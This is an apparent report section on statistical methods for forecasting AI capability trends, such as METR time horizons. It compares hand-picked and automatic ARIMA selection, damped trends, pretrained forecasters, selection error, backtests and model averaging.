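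The forecaster has to choose which data to use well before choosing p, d or q. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects AI capabilities to the end of 2030 with a straight line through the logarithms of METR's 80% horizons. It fits the line to the 10 of METR's 32 systems whose names contain "gpt". The rule is clear, and the paper states it and plots the other 22 systems. But the 10 include four versions of GPT-4 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so they are not a list of record-setting systems. Another equally reasonable-sounding rule would give a different slope. Using an algorithm to choose the order doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster selects the systems before running it and can run it several times on different selections.

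A forecaster can limit this freedom by writing down the data source, the scale, the grid, the treatment of known breaks and the number of differences before calculating any forecast. It also helps to decide in advance to include a drift if the series consists of records. The forecaster can then use AICc to choose p and q. In a short series both will usually be zero, because with 11 changes and a drift, the first autocorrelation has to reach about 0.55 before adding a lag lowers AICc. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the written decisions, which readers can examine.

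## How hand-picked and automatic choices have compared in forecasting tests

Researchers test whether an analyst or a program picks better models by hiding the end of an old series, having both forecast the hidden part and comparing the errors. Most of these tests use business and economic series, which exist in the thousands.

### Box–Jenkins by hand and by program

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports on a competition between 24 forecasting methods on up to 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. The methods had to forecast up to six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead.

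Nearly all the methods ran automatically. The main exception was Box–Jenkins, which took analysts more than an hour per series, so they applied it to only 111 series, every ninth on the list.

The extra work brought little benefit. On yearly series, Box–Jenkins did about as well as single exponential smoothing, which updates one number at each step:

new forecast = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous forecast

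This method has no trend and gives the same forecast for every future date, so it should do badly on series that keep rising. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that Box–Jenkins failed to beat it because its forecasts extended trends too far. They also found that simple methods did much better on data from individual firms, while sophisticated ones were at their best on national economic data. They believe sophistication matters less when a series is noisier.

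Several researchers then reran the competition with automatic Box–Jenkins programs. According to Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, the programs forecast about as well as the analysts or better. Makridakis and Hibon also ran a commercial program on the same 111 series, and its average percentage error was about the same as the analysts'. (They show the errors in charts, without exact values.)

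Armstrong and Lusk (1983) point out in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that the competition covered only extrapolation, because no data on causes were available. It therefore tested how well analysts read patterns in a series. They had little chance to use what they might know about the firm or industry behind it, so the tie doesn't show that human knowledge is useless.

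Single exponential smoothing beat Box–Jenkins overall in this competition and in two others, from 1979 and 1993. A persistence forecast with a seasonal adjustment also beat Box–Jenkins, but by less. This is surprising because Box–Jenkins selects from ARIMA models, which include both methods. Without the seasonal adjustment, persistence is ARIMA(0,1,0) and exponential smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1).

### Why ARIMA models lost to simpler methods

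The program did as well as the analysts, so Makridakis and Hibon could run it on all 1,001 series and change one step of the procedure at a time.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| Remove the seasonal pattern before fitting | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |
| Take logarithms or a similar transformation where needed | Slightly better, with a gain that grows with distance but is significant only 18 steps ahead |
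| Subtract a straight line instead of differencing | Slightly worse for near dates, slightly better for distant ones |
| Use a damped trend instead of differencing | Consistently better |
| Always use one or two autoregressive lags, or one lag of each kind | At least as good as choosing the order for each series |

The last row suggests that choosing p and q, the step analysts find hardest, did not improve the forecasts. A small fixed model forecast at least as well, even though its residuals sometimes failed the usual checks. How the procedure handled the trend mattered most, as in the METR example in the previous section.

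A damped trend adds a little less at each step:

forecast h steps ahead = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest slope

With the damping parameter φ at 0.9, each step is 10% smaller than the one before, so total future growth can't exceed nine times the latest slope. The quarterly METR series stood at 320 minutes at the end of 2025, and its natural logarithm had risen by an average of 0.41 a quarter. Reaching a one-month horizon takes 8.4 times that slope. The undamped trend reaches one month in early 2028, and the trend with φ at 0.9 reaches it in 2032. With φ at 0.85, the trend never reaches one month, because total growth stays below 5.7 times the slope.

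Damping improved forecasts in the competition because few business trends continue unchanged. METR's horizons and the ECI have, if anything, sped up since 2023, so damping would probably have made past forecasts of them worse. Makridakis and Hibon also tested their alternatives on series where Box–Jenkins had already done badly, which may make the alternatives look better than they are. Their result is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular trend will fade.

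### People against AIC

*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) compared people's choices of model with automatic selection by an information criterion. The 693 participants included 487 students and 90 forecasting practitioners. For each of 32 monthly series, participants saw five years of data and chose a model to forecast the sixth.

The four candidates were all versions of exponential smoothing, which differed in whether they included a damped trend and a seasonal pattern. About half of the participants looked at the forecasts on a chart and picked one. The others said whether the series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and the software chose the model that matched their answers. The algorithm picked the model with the lowest AIC.

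Participants who answered the two questions ranked the models about as well as AIC on average, and those who picked a forecast directly did worse. Both groups chose the worst of the four models less often than AIC did. Individual scores ranged from 32% to 83% of the maximum.

The comparison also depends on the error measure. Both groups had a lower average percentage error than AIC. The other main measure divides each error by the average error of a one-step persistence forecast on the earlier data. On this measure, the group that answered questions tied with AIC, and the group that picked directly did worse.

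AIC and the participants differed most in how often they chose a trend:

| Who or what chose | Share of choices with a trend |
|---|---|
| AIC | 22% |
| Participants who picked a forecast | 49% |
| Participants who answered two questions | 54% |
| Model that proved best in the sixth year | 44% |

AIC selected a trend only half as often as one was useful, while people selected one slightly too often. In the METR example, AICc also selected a model without drift, which forecast no growth. For a series of capability records, leaving out a real trend is usually a worse mistake than including an unneeded one, because the error grows with every step.

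Petropoulos and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts from the participant's model and AIC's model, with equal weight, worked better than using either alone. The combined forecast had a lower average percentage error than AIC's for 99% of participants and a lower scaled error for 90%. Averaging also narrowed the gap between good and bad judges. In the group that answered questions, scaled errors ranged from 0.88 to 1.20 before averaging and from 0.86 to 1.00 afterward.

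Averaging is less attractive when a forecaster has good reason to reject one of the forecasts. In the METR example, the hand-picked model's forecast doubled every 154 days and the automatic model's forecast stayed flat. Their average on the log scale doubled every 308 days, which is longer than any doubling time METR has reported.

The experiment is a limited guide to capability forecasting. Participants chose between smoothing models, not ARIMA orders, and had 60 observations per series, about three times as many as most capability series contain. They did not know where the data came from, so they couldn't use outside knowledge. Petropoulos and colleagues also picked the series so that AIC found the best model in exactly half of them. AIC did so in only 36% of all 1,428 monthly series in the collection they drew from, so the selection probably favoured the algorithm.

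Experience made little difference. Practitioners did significantly better than students in only one comparison, on scaled error in the group that answered questions. Across all responses, differences between participants (standard deviation 0.03) were also much smaller than differences between series (0.56).

### A test on AI benchmark scores

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues compared forecasting methods on benchmark data. They used 12 datasets with dated items, such as patents, medical abstracts and legal cases, and grouped each system's scores by item date. The 19 systems came from four open-weight families, and six were second runs of Qwen3 systems in "thinking" mode, so the systems were far from independent.

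Each method forecast the next year or month using only earlier scores, with at least five years of history for yearly forecasts and 12 months for monthly ones. Thomas and colleagues also ran the methods on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with monthly problems and results for 28 systems. The table shows mean absolute errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.0200 means an average error of two percentage points.

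| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.0308 | 0.0216 | 0.155 |
| Straight line | 0.0276 | 0.0153 | 0.085 |
| Damped trend | 0.0236 | 0.0139 | 0.087 |
| ARIMA chosen by AICc | 0.0227 | 0.0143 | 0.103 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 0.0209 | 0.0137 | 0.091 |
| Persistence | 0.0200 | 0.0174 | 0.085 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained model | 0.0194 | 0.0134 | 0.088 |

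ARIMA had a 13% larger error than persistence on yearly data and an 18% smaller one on monthly data. The length of the history probably explains much of this difference. With five values, the total AICc penalty is 10 for a model with only a mean and a variance, and 30 if it also has one lag, so the program can do little more than repeat the mean or the latest value. Repeating the mean was the worst method in the table, so a program that sometimes chose it would do somewhat worse than persistence, as ARIMA did. Monthly histories range from 12 values to more than 150, which is enough to estimate a lag.

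Noise also gives ARIMA an advantage on monthly data. In StreamingQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, a yearly score uses about 1,160 questions and a monthly one about 108, which makes the monthly score roughly three times as noisy. A persistence forecast repeats the latest score, including all its noise. If a system's true score stayed constant, the squared error of persistence would average 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. The mean of k past scores would have an average squared error of σ² × (1 + 1/k), so averaging could reduce the typical error by up to 29% compared with persistence. Single exponential smoothing achieved a 21% reduction. The historical mean still did badly because true scores do change, so older scores become misleading.

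The LiveCodeBench result is harder to explain. The benchmark has only about 44 problems a month, so averaging several months should help by reducing noise. For a system that solves half the problems, chance alone would make two successive months differ by about 8.5 percentage points on average, which is as large as the persistence forecast's error. But the scores also shifted a great deal over time. In a separate comparison, forecasting with the score from one month earlier gave an average error of 8.2 percentage points, and using the score from 12 months earlier gave 18.7. Such shifts make methods that average older months less accurate, and there were at most 23 months of data for estimating how much weight ARIMA should give those months.

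The ranking of methods on LiveCodeBench also rests on little evidence. The data run from May 2023 to April 2025, which leaves 12 months to forecast after the required year of history. All 28 systems faced the same problems each month, so an unusually hard month raised the errors of many forecasts at once. Persistence beat the historical mean in every robustness check, reducing error by 37% to 49% in most of them. Its lead over exponential smoothing or a straight line is too small to be strong evidence that it forecasts better.

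Thomas and colleagues measured this kind of shared error on their main datasets by splitting each forecast error into the average error across all 19 systems and the part specific to one system. Monthly persistence forecasts had a 20% smaller error than the historical mean, but the advantage fell to 3% once the researchers removed the shared part. Persistence therefore predicted the general level of scores well, but was no better than the historical mean at picking the best system for the next month. The best method can depend on whether the forecast is meant to estimate when a capability will arrive, which requires predicting the level of scores, or to help choose a system to deploy, which requires predicting the ranking.

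These results don't settle whether to choose models for frontier trends by hand. No analyst selected a model for any of the series, so the study compares automatic methods only with each other. The systems also stayed the same while the test items changed, so a method that does well here may do badly on a series of new systems. Persistence, for example, would do badly on such a series. Finally, every forecast was for one step ahead, where a wrong trend causes much less error than it does several years out.

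A direct test would require analysts and programs to forecast the same capability series from the same past dates. The analysts would also have to choose a model without having seen the later scores, which rules out most people who follow the field today. Even then, the test would be small, because the 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 allow only eight one-step forecasts if each uses at least ten earlier records.

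### Pretrained models and strong trends

Chronos-2, the best method on the main datasets, needs no choice of order. It is a neural network trained on a large collection of time series, and it forecasts a new series without being fitted to it. It beat the next-best method by only about 3% on both yearly and monthly data.

*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) examined how earlier and smaller versions of Chronos handle trends. On 36 real series from 19 datasets, the Chronos-Bolt version had the lowest average error of six methods. But its advantage came mainly from series with weak trends, where its scaled error was 0.98, versus 1.67 for exponential smoothing with a trend. On the half of the series with stronger trends, the errors were 1.39 and 1.64, and the difference was not statistically significant.

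To find out why, Cherif generated artificial series with a known trend and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope over the next 24 steps. A ratio of 1 means the forecast continued the trend correctly, and 0 means it was flat.

| True trend | Chronos-Bolt | Exponential smoothing with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Exponential | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Flattening | 0.49 | 1.34 |

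Chronos-Bolt extended every kind of trend too little. This reduces its errors when an apparent trend is only noise, much as damping did in the 1982 competition, but it is a serious weakness when a capability series continues its trend. If the same shrinkage applied to the logarithms of METR's time horizons, a doubling time of 138 days would become 173 days, and forecast growth over two years would be 19-fold instead of 39-fold. In raw minutes, where the trend is exponential, the forecast would fall even further below the trend.

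Short histories may make this worse. Cherif notes that Chronos's developers reported that it tends to underestimate trends when given too little of a series, and capability series are very short. The intervals were also too narrow. Those meant to contain the true value 80% of the time did so 77% of the time for Chronos-Bolt and 58% for Chronos-T5. Cherif tested only small versions of both and expects larger ones to behave similarly, but did not test those or Chronos-2.

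## What a wrong choice of model does to a forecast

A forecast from a trend line can miss because a new system lies above or below the trend, because the forecaster estimated the slope from a few noisy points, or because the true trend is not a line. Let y be the outcome and f the true trend on the forecast date. Let f̂ be the value on the fitted curve, and f* the value the same form of curve would give if every past point lay exactly on the true trend. Then

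y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f* − f̂) + (f − f*)

The three brackets are noise, parameter error and selection error. Measuring the same systems more accurately would reduce the parameter error but not the selection error.

The table below applies this to the seven METR systems used as an example throughout, assuming the forecaster used a straight line when the quadratic was right. Each entry is the factor by which the forecast is typically too high or too low.

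| Time after the last system | Noise | Parameter error | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 70 |

On the log scale, the error from noise stays the same size however far ahead the forecast is, as long as deviations from the trend fade. The error from estimating the parameters eventually grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is. The error from choosing the wrong model grows with the square of that distance in this example, because the fitted line leaves out the trend's squared term.

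One year after Claude Opus 4.5, the line forecasts a horizon of 31 hours, with a 95% prediction interval of 7 to 130 hours. The quadratic forecasts 208 hours, which is outside that interval. The seven points can't rule out either curve. The squared term has a t-statistic of 1.8, below the 2.8 needed for significance.

Prediction errors also grow over longer time gaps in methods that don't extrapolate a trend. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method in which AI judges compare a new system with older reference systems. For science tasks, the squared error in predicting systems from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. The exact values are uncertain because there were only eight target systems, but the last increase is very large.

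### Why the usual interval is too narrow

A standard prediction interval covers noise and sometimes parameter error, but it treats the form of the model as known. *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference* (Chatfield, 1995) argues that uncertainty about the form is likely to be more serious than the sources of error to which statisticians have given far more attention. An analyst who searches many models for the best fit is admitting that they don't know the true one. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) points out that it is illogical to then compute an interval as if the best-fitting model were known to be true.

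The search for a model also makes the noise look smaller than it is. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (2017) shows that when AIC or BIC selects a model with unnecessary terms, that model's estimate of the noise variance is lower than the true model's. For example, if the true trend were a straight line with independent normal noise, AIC would still pick a quadratic in about 31% of seven-point series, because the noise in them happened to bend. In those series, the quadratic's estimate of the noise variance would be about a third too low on average, which by itself would make an interval about a fifth too narrow.

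Larger searches do more damage. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a simulation in which Adams applied 114 regression strategies to data with no real relationship. The average p-value should have been 0.5, but it was below 0.01 for every strategy that selected its variables with a stepwise search or a similar criterion.

An analyst could choose the model on one part of the data and compute the interval on the rest. *Two sources of poor coverage of confidence intervals after model selection* (2017) separates the problem of re-using the data from the problem of choosing a wrong model. Splitting the data deals only with re-use. With 14 systems, it would also leave very few for choosing the curve, making a wrong choice more likely.

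Chatfield lists several other reasons why more than 5% of outcomes fall outside 95% intervals. The errors may not follow a normal distribution, the analyst has to estimate the parameters, and the underlying process may change. Parameter error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is usually the least of these problems, but it can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, and every frontier series in this report has fewer than that.

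When Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, the errors on later data were typically about twice as large as those on the data used for fitting. The ratio was higher for the more complicated networks, which had fitted the original data better. In another of Chatfield's examples, a stationary and a non-stationary model both fitted the same series plausibly, but the non-stationary model gave much wider forecast intervals. The wider intervals were more realistic, because the series later rose sharply and both models forecast it poorly.

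### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used METR's individual task results to measure how much the choice of curve matters. Unlike METR, Moss estimated the systems' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

Moss tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. To compare them, he used a score that adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. The predicted probabilities were also almost equally accurate. The forecasts were much further apart:

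| Curve | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates from the linear and quadratic curves are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. In both cases, the quadratic curve's mean date falls before the start of the linear curve's 95% interval. All these intervals exclude the uncertainty in human task times.

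(Moss's linear curve reaches one month almost a year later than the line through seven systems, although the doubling times are similar. Moss probably counted a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the 167 working hours that Kwa and colleagues used. At 4.3 months per doubling, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would pass 167 hours in September 2027.)

A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more strongly curved forms would probably not fit the earlier trend well. He guessed that a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best over the whole period. Moss then merged METR's old and new data and refitted all four curves. The curves' scores were even closer this time, within about 3 points of each other.

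The older data therefore did not settle the question. They also introduced a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fits well. A line with a break is close to the form that did best in Epoch AI's comparison, but Moss did not fit one to the merged data because the computation takes a long time. Moss prefers to leave out the early systems. That is reasonable if progress really changed speed in 2024, but anyone who thinks the change was temporary has good reason to keep them in.

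Moss also claimed that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. METR published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random from those of the same length, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate more than the easiest ones raise it.

The METR researcher disputed this, saying that METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty because METR fits it to all tasks of each length. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty. The claim of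 a tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful.

The definition also affects the dates. Under the linear curve, it moves the date of a one-month horizon at 80% by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. Under the quadratic, the date moves by 11 months. Only the quadratic result is consistent with Moss's statement that the definition shifts timelines by no more than about a year.

### Three fitting windows

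A forecaster who chooses a straight line still has to choose the start date of the data used to fit it. METR's doubling times for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024 all come from straight lines on the same log scale. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Data since | Doubling time, days | After one year | After two years | One-month horizon (167 hours) |
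|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 93 hours | 1,611 hours | February 2027 |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest after one year and 23 times the lowest after two.

A long fitting window estimates the trend's parameters more precisely but may combine periods with different rates of progress. If systems arrive at a steady rate, halving the window to avoid this makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because it halves both the number of points and their spread in time.

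Later measurements favour the faster rates, but only weakly. For February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the three rates predict about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours. METR's headline measurement was 12 hours, above all three, but its estimate from private tasks was 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest. For mid-April, when Claude Mythos Preview was available to selected organisations, the rates predict about 9, 11 and 16 hours. METR's measurement of at least 16 hours fits only the fastest, but it is at the edge of what the task suite can measure. METR's results from November 2026 use new tasks, so they can't be compared directly with a forecast that starts from 320 minutes on the old suite.

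An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though with great uncertainty. Starting from 224 minutes instead of 320 delays every later date by the same half a doubling time or so, which is 46 to 101 days depending on the window. METR also found that treating all tasks longer than eight hours as eight-hour tasks lowers the horizons by 10–15%, which would cause a shorter delay.

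### The growth-shape parameter in the AI Futures model

More elaborate forecasts can depend just as heavily on the shape of the trend. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, built a model that predicts when AI will fully automate coding, which it defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last.

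If the next doubling takes a time T and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then N doublings take

T × (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

When d is 1, growth is exponential and the total is N × T. When d is below 1, the total cannot exceed T / (1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. When d is above 1, growth is slower than exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes T = 131 days and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Going from 320 minutes to 125 years of working time takes about 15.5 doublings, which is 5.6 years if d is 1, 3.3 years if d is 0.92 and 2.2 years if d is 0.85. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because in the actual model the difficulty of doublings is measured in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The difference is hard to see in early data. With d at 0.92, the sixth doubling would take 86 days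 instead of 131, but METR's horizons are typically uncertain by a factor of two.

A METR article by one of the original paper's main authors reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of full coding automation between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on it. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. With the parameters that one of the model's builders prefers, purely exponential growth gives a date of 2035.

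To reduce this dependence, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of the 33 in the AI Futures model. The author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the growth factor, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give narrower intervals. A simple model is easier to check and less prone to overfitting, but it can give a narrow interval just because its structure rules out other possibilities. Fewer parameters therefore don't guarantee a smaller selection error.

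AI Futures' revisions show how both model structure and data affect a forecast. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One change was to the estimate of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. AI Futures later added evidence other than time horizons to the model, and the dates became only slightly earlier.

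### Backtests of capability forecasts

The errors in a backtest (another word for a hindcast) include selection error, which a formula based on one model leaves out.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on 38 systems and six benchmarks. They used expanding-window cross-validation, dividing the systems by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They counted only frontier systems towards the error.

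Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from either the release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a score. The measure is either Elo, a rating based on people's choices between the answers of two systems, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between systems. The table shows root mean square errors, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

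| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

The worst method had more than twice the error of the best on the same data. The ranking is uncertain because few frontier systems were available for testing, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how their methods perform over longer periods.

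They used the Elo method for their actual forecasts because almost all public frontier systems had Elo ratings. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with simple software around the system, and 87% with the best available software. This 33-point difference is far larger than any of the backtest errors, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice among the six methods.

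Their intervals for distant milestones were wide. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they expected systems to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval covers only the uncertainty within the chosen method. They fitted their curves mostly to systems from before reasoning models, and warned that progress might be faster than forecast.

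*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a backtest that starts at the beginning of September 2024, just as reasoning systems arrived. A line fitted to frontier capabilities up to that date underestimated capabilities over the following year. The paper calls the error slight and the starting date close to the most pessimistic possible choice.

An error in forecast capability may look larger when converted into a time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024. Adding 0.352 units a year, the slope before the estimated break, gives a rough forecast of 2.21 for the release date of GPT-5, but the measured value was 2.65. Under the paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons, this gap of 0.44 units makes the forecast horizon too short by a factor of about five.

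The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This interval also seems to include only parameter error. Its upper end is 11.5 times its lower end, and the interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, already produces a ratio of 11.4 over three years, before allowing for noise, a change of trend or errors in the conversion.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves and Thomas and colleagues' test on benchmark items also scored forecasts on later data. None of these backtests covers forecasts more than about a year ahead. In 2025, METR's researchers forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in about four to five years, and nobody has yet measured how large the errors typically are in forecasts that far ahead.

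### What the remedies assume

Model averaging is the most direct remedy. The analyst computes a forecast distribution under each model and combines them, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. The variance of the result is

average variance within the models + variance between their mean forecasts

The second term is the part that a single best model leaves out.

Draper applied the method to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. He estimated how likely the seals were to erode at 31 °F, the temperature predicted for the launch, when no earlier flight had launched below 53 °F. Five of his six models fitted the 23 earlier flights almost identically but diverged at 31 °F, with average estimates of the probability ranging from 54% to 97%. Averaging across the models more than doubled the variance compared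 with the standard model alone. Capability curves that agree on past systems can likewise diverge just beyond the data.

Moss's curves can be combined in the same way. Giving the linear, power-law and quadratic curves equal weight puts the 125-year horizon around the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of about 17 months, compared with 7 months under the linear curve alone. Disagreement between the curves accounts for about 60% of the variance in that date, and a little under half for the one-month horizon. The saturating curve has to be left out because it almost never reaches either threshold. Giving it a quarter of the weight would add a chance of about one in four that the horizon never reaches the threshold, so there would be no meaningful average date.

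In short series, the weights can depend heavily on which criterion is used to calculate them. For the seven METR systems, weights based on AIC give the quadratic 73% and the line 27%, while weights based on AICc give the quadratic less than 1%. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts for November 2026 gives about 125 hours with the AIC weights and 31 hours with the AICc weights. Equal weights avoid this problem, but the average forecast still depends on which curves are included. Adding two more accelerating curves, for example, would raise it.

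Averaging also assumes that the list of models includes something close to the truth. In 1980, ten economic models forecast an oil price of about $39 for 1986 under the scenario that experts considered most representative. The spread between the models implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all ten models and twelve scenarios and added an assumed amount of noise, which widened the interval to $20 to $92. Even then, $13 was just below the 1st percentile. Draper acknowledges that nobody knows how much probability to set aside for possibilities not on the list.

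Priors on the shape of the curve let a forecaster use knowledge that isn't in the series, such as expected limits on computing power. That knowledge needs to be sound, because a short series can hardly correct it. When Moss fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

In the seven-system example, the forecast depends strongly on the prior. A forecaster who starts from a straight line but allows some bend can put a normal prior centred on zero on the coefficient of the squared term. If the prior's standard deviation equals that coefficient's standard error, the forecast for November 2026 is 80 hours. Halving the prior's standard deviation lowers the forecast to 45 hours, and doubling it raises the forecast to 142. Reporting the forecast under several priors shows readers how much of it comes from the prior.

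Damped trends assume that growth slows over time. If each quarter's growth in log horizon is 10% smaller than the last, the forecast from METR's data since 2023 falls from 37 hours to 24. Damping improved forecasts of the business series in the 1982 competition, but recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low more often than too high.

Shortening the horizon reduces all the errors that grow with distance, and it reduces selection error the most. Three months after the last system, the line and the quadratic differ by a factor of two, which is hardly more than the noise. A forecaster can issue short-range forecasts regularly and revise the curve as results arrive. These forecasts are useful only to people who can act within a few months, which may not be enough time to develop new safeguards or pass a law.

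Forecasters can use published backtests to base prediction intervals on actual forecast errors. Chatfield describes a method from 1971 that sets the width of the interval at each forecast horizon using the spread of errors at that horizon in expanding-window cross-validation. The method needs no formula for the errors, but it assumes that future changes of trend will be about as large and as frequent as past ones. With fewer than 20 systems, it also has only a few errors to use at a one-year horizon, and many of these come from forecasts of the same target.

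A backtest is informative only if the forecaster uses the scores that were available on each past date and reports every curve tried. A forecaster who reports only the curve with the best backtest will understate its error, for the same reason that a selected model's fit looks too good.
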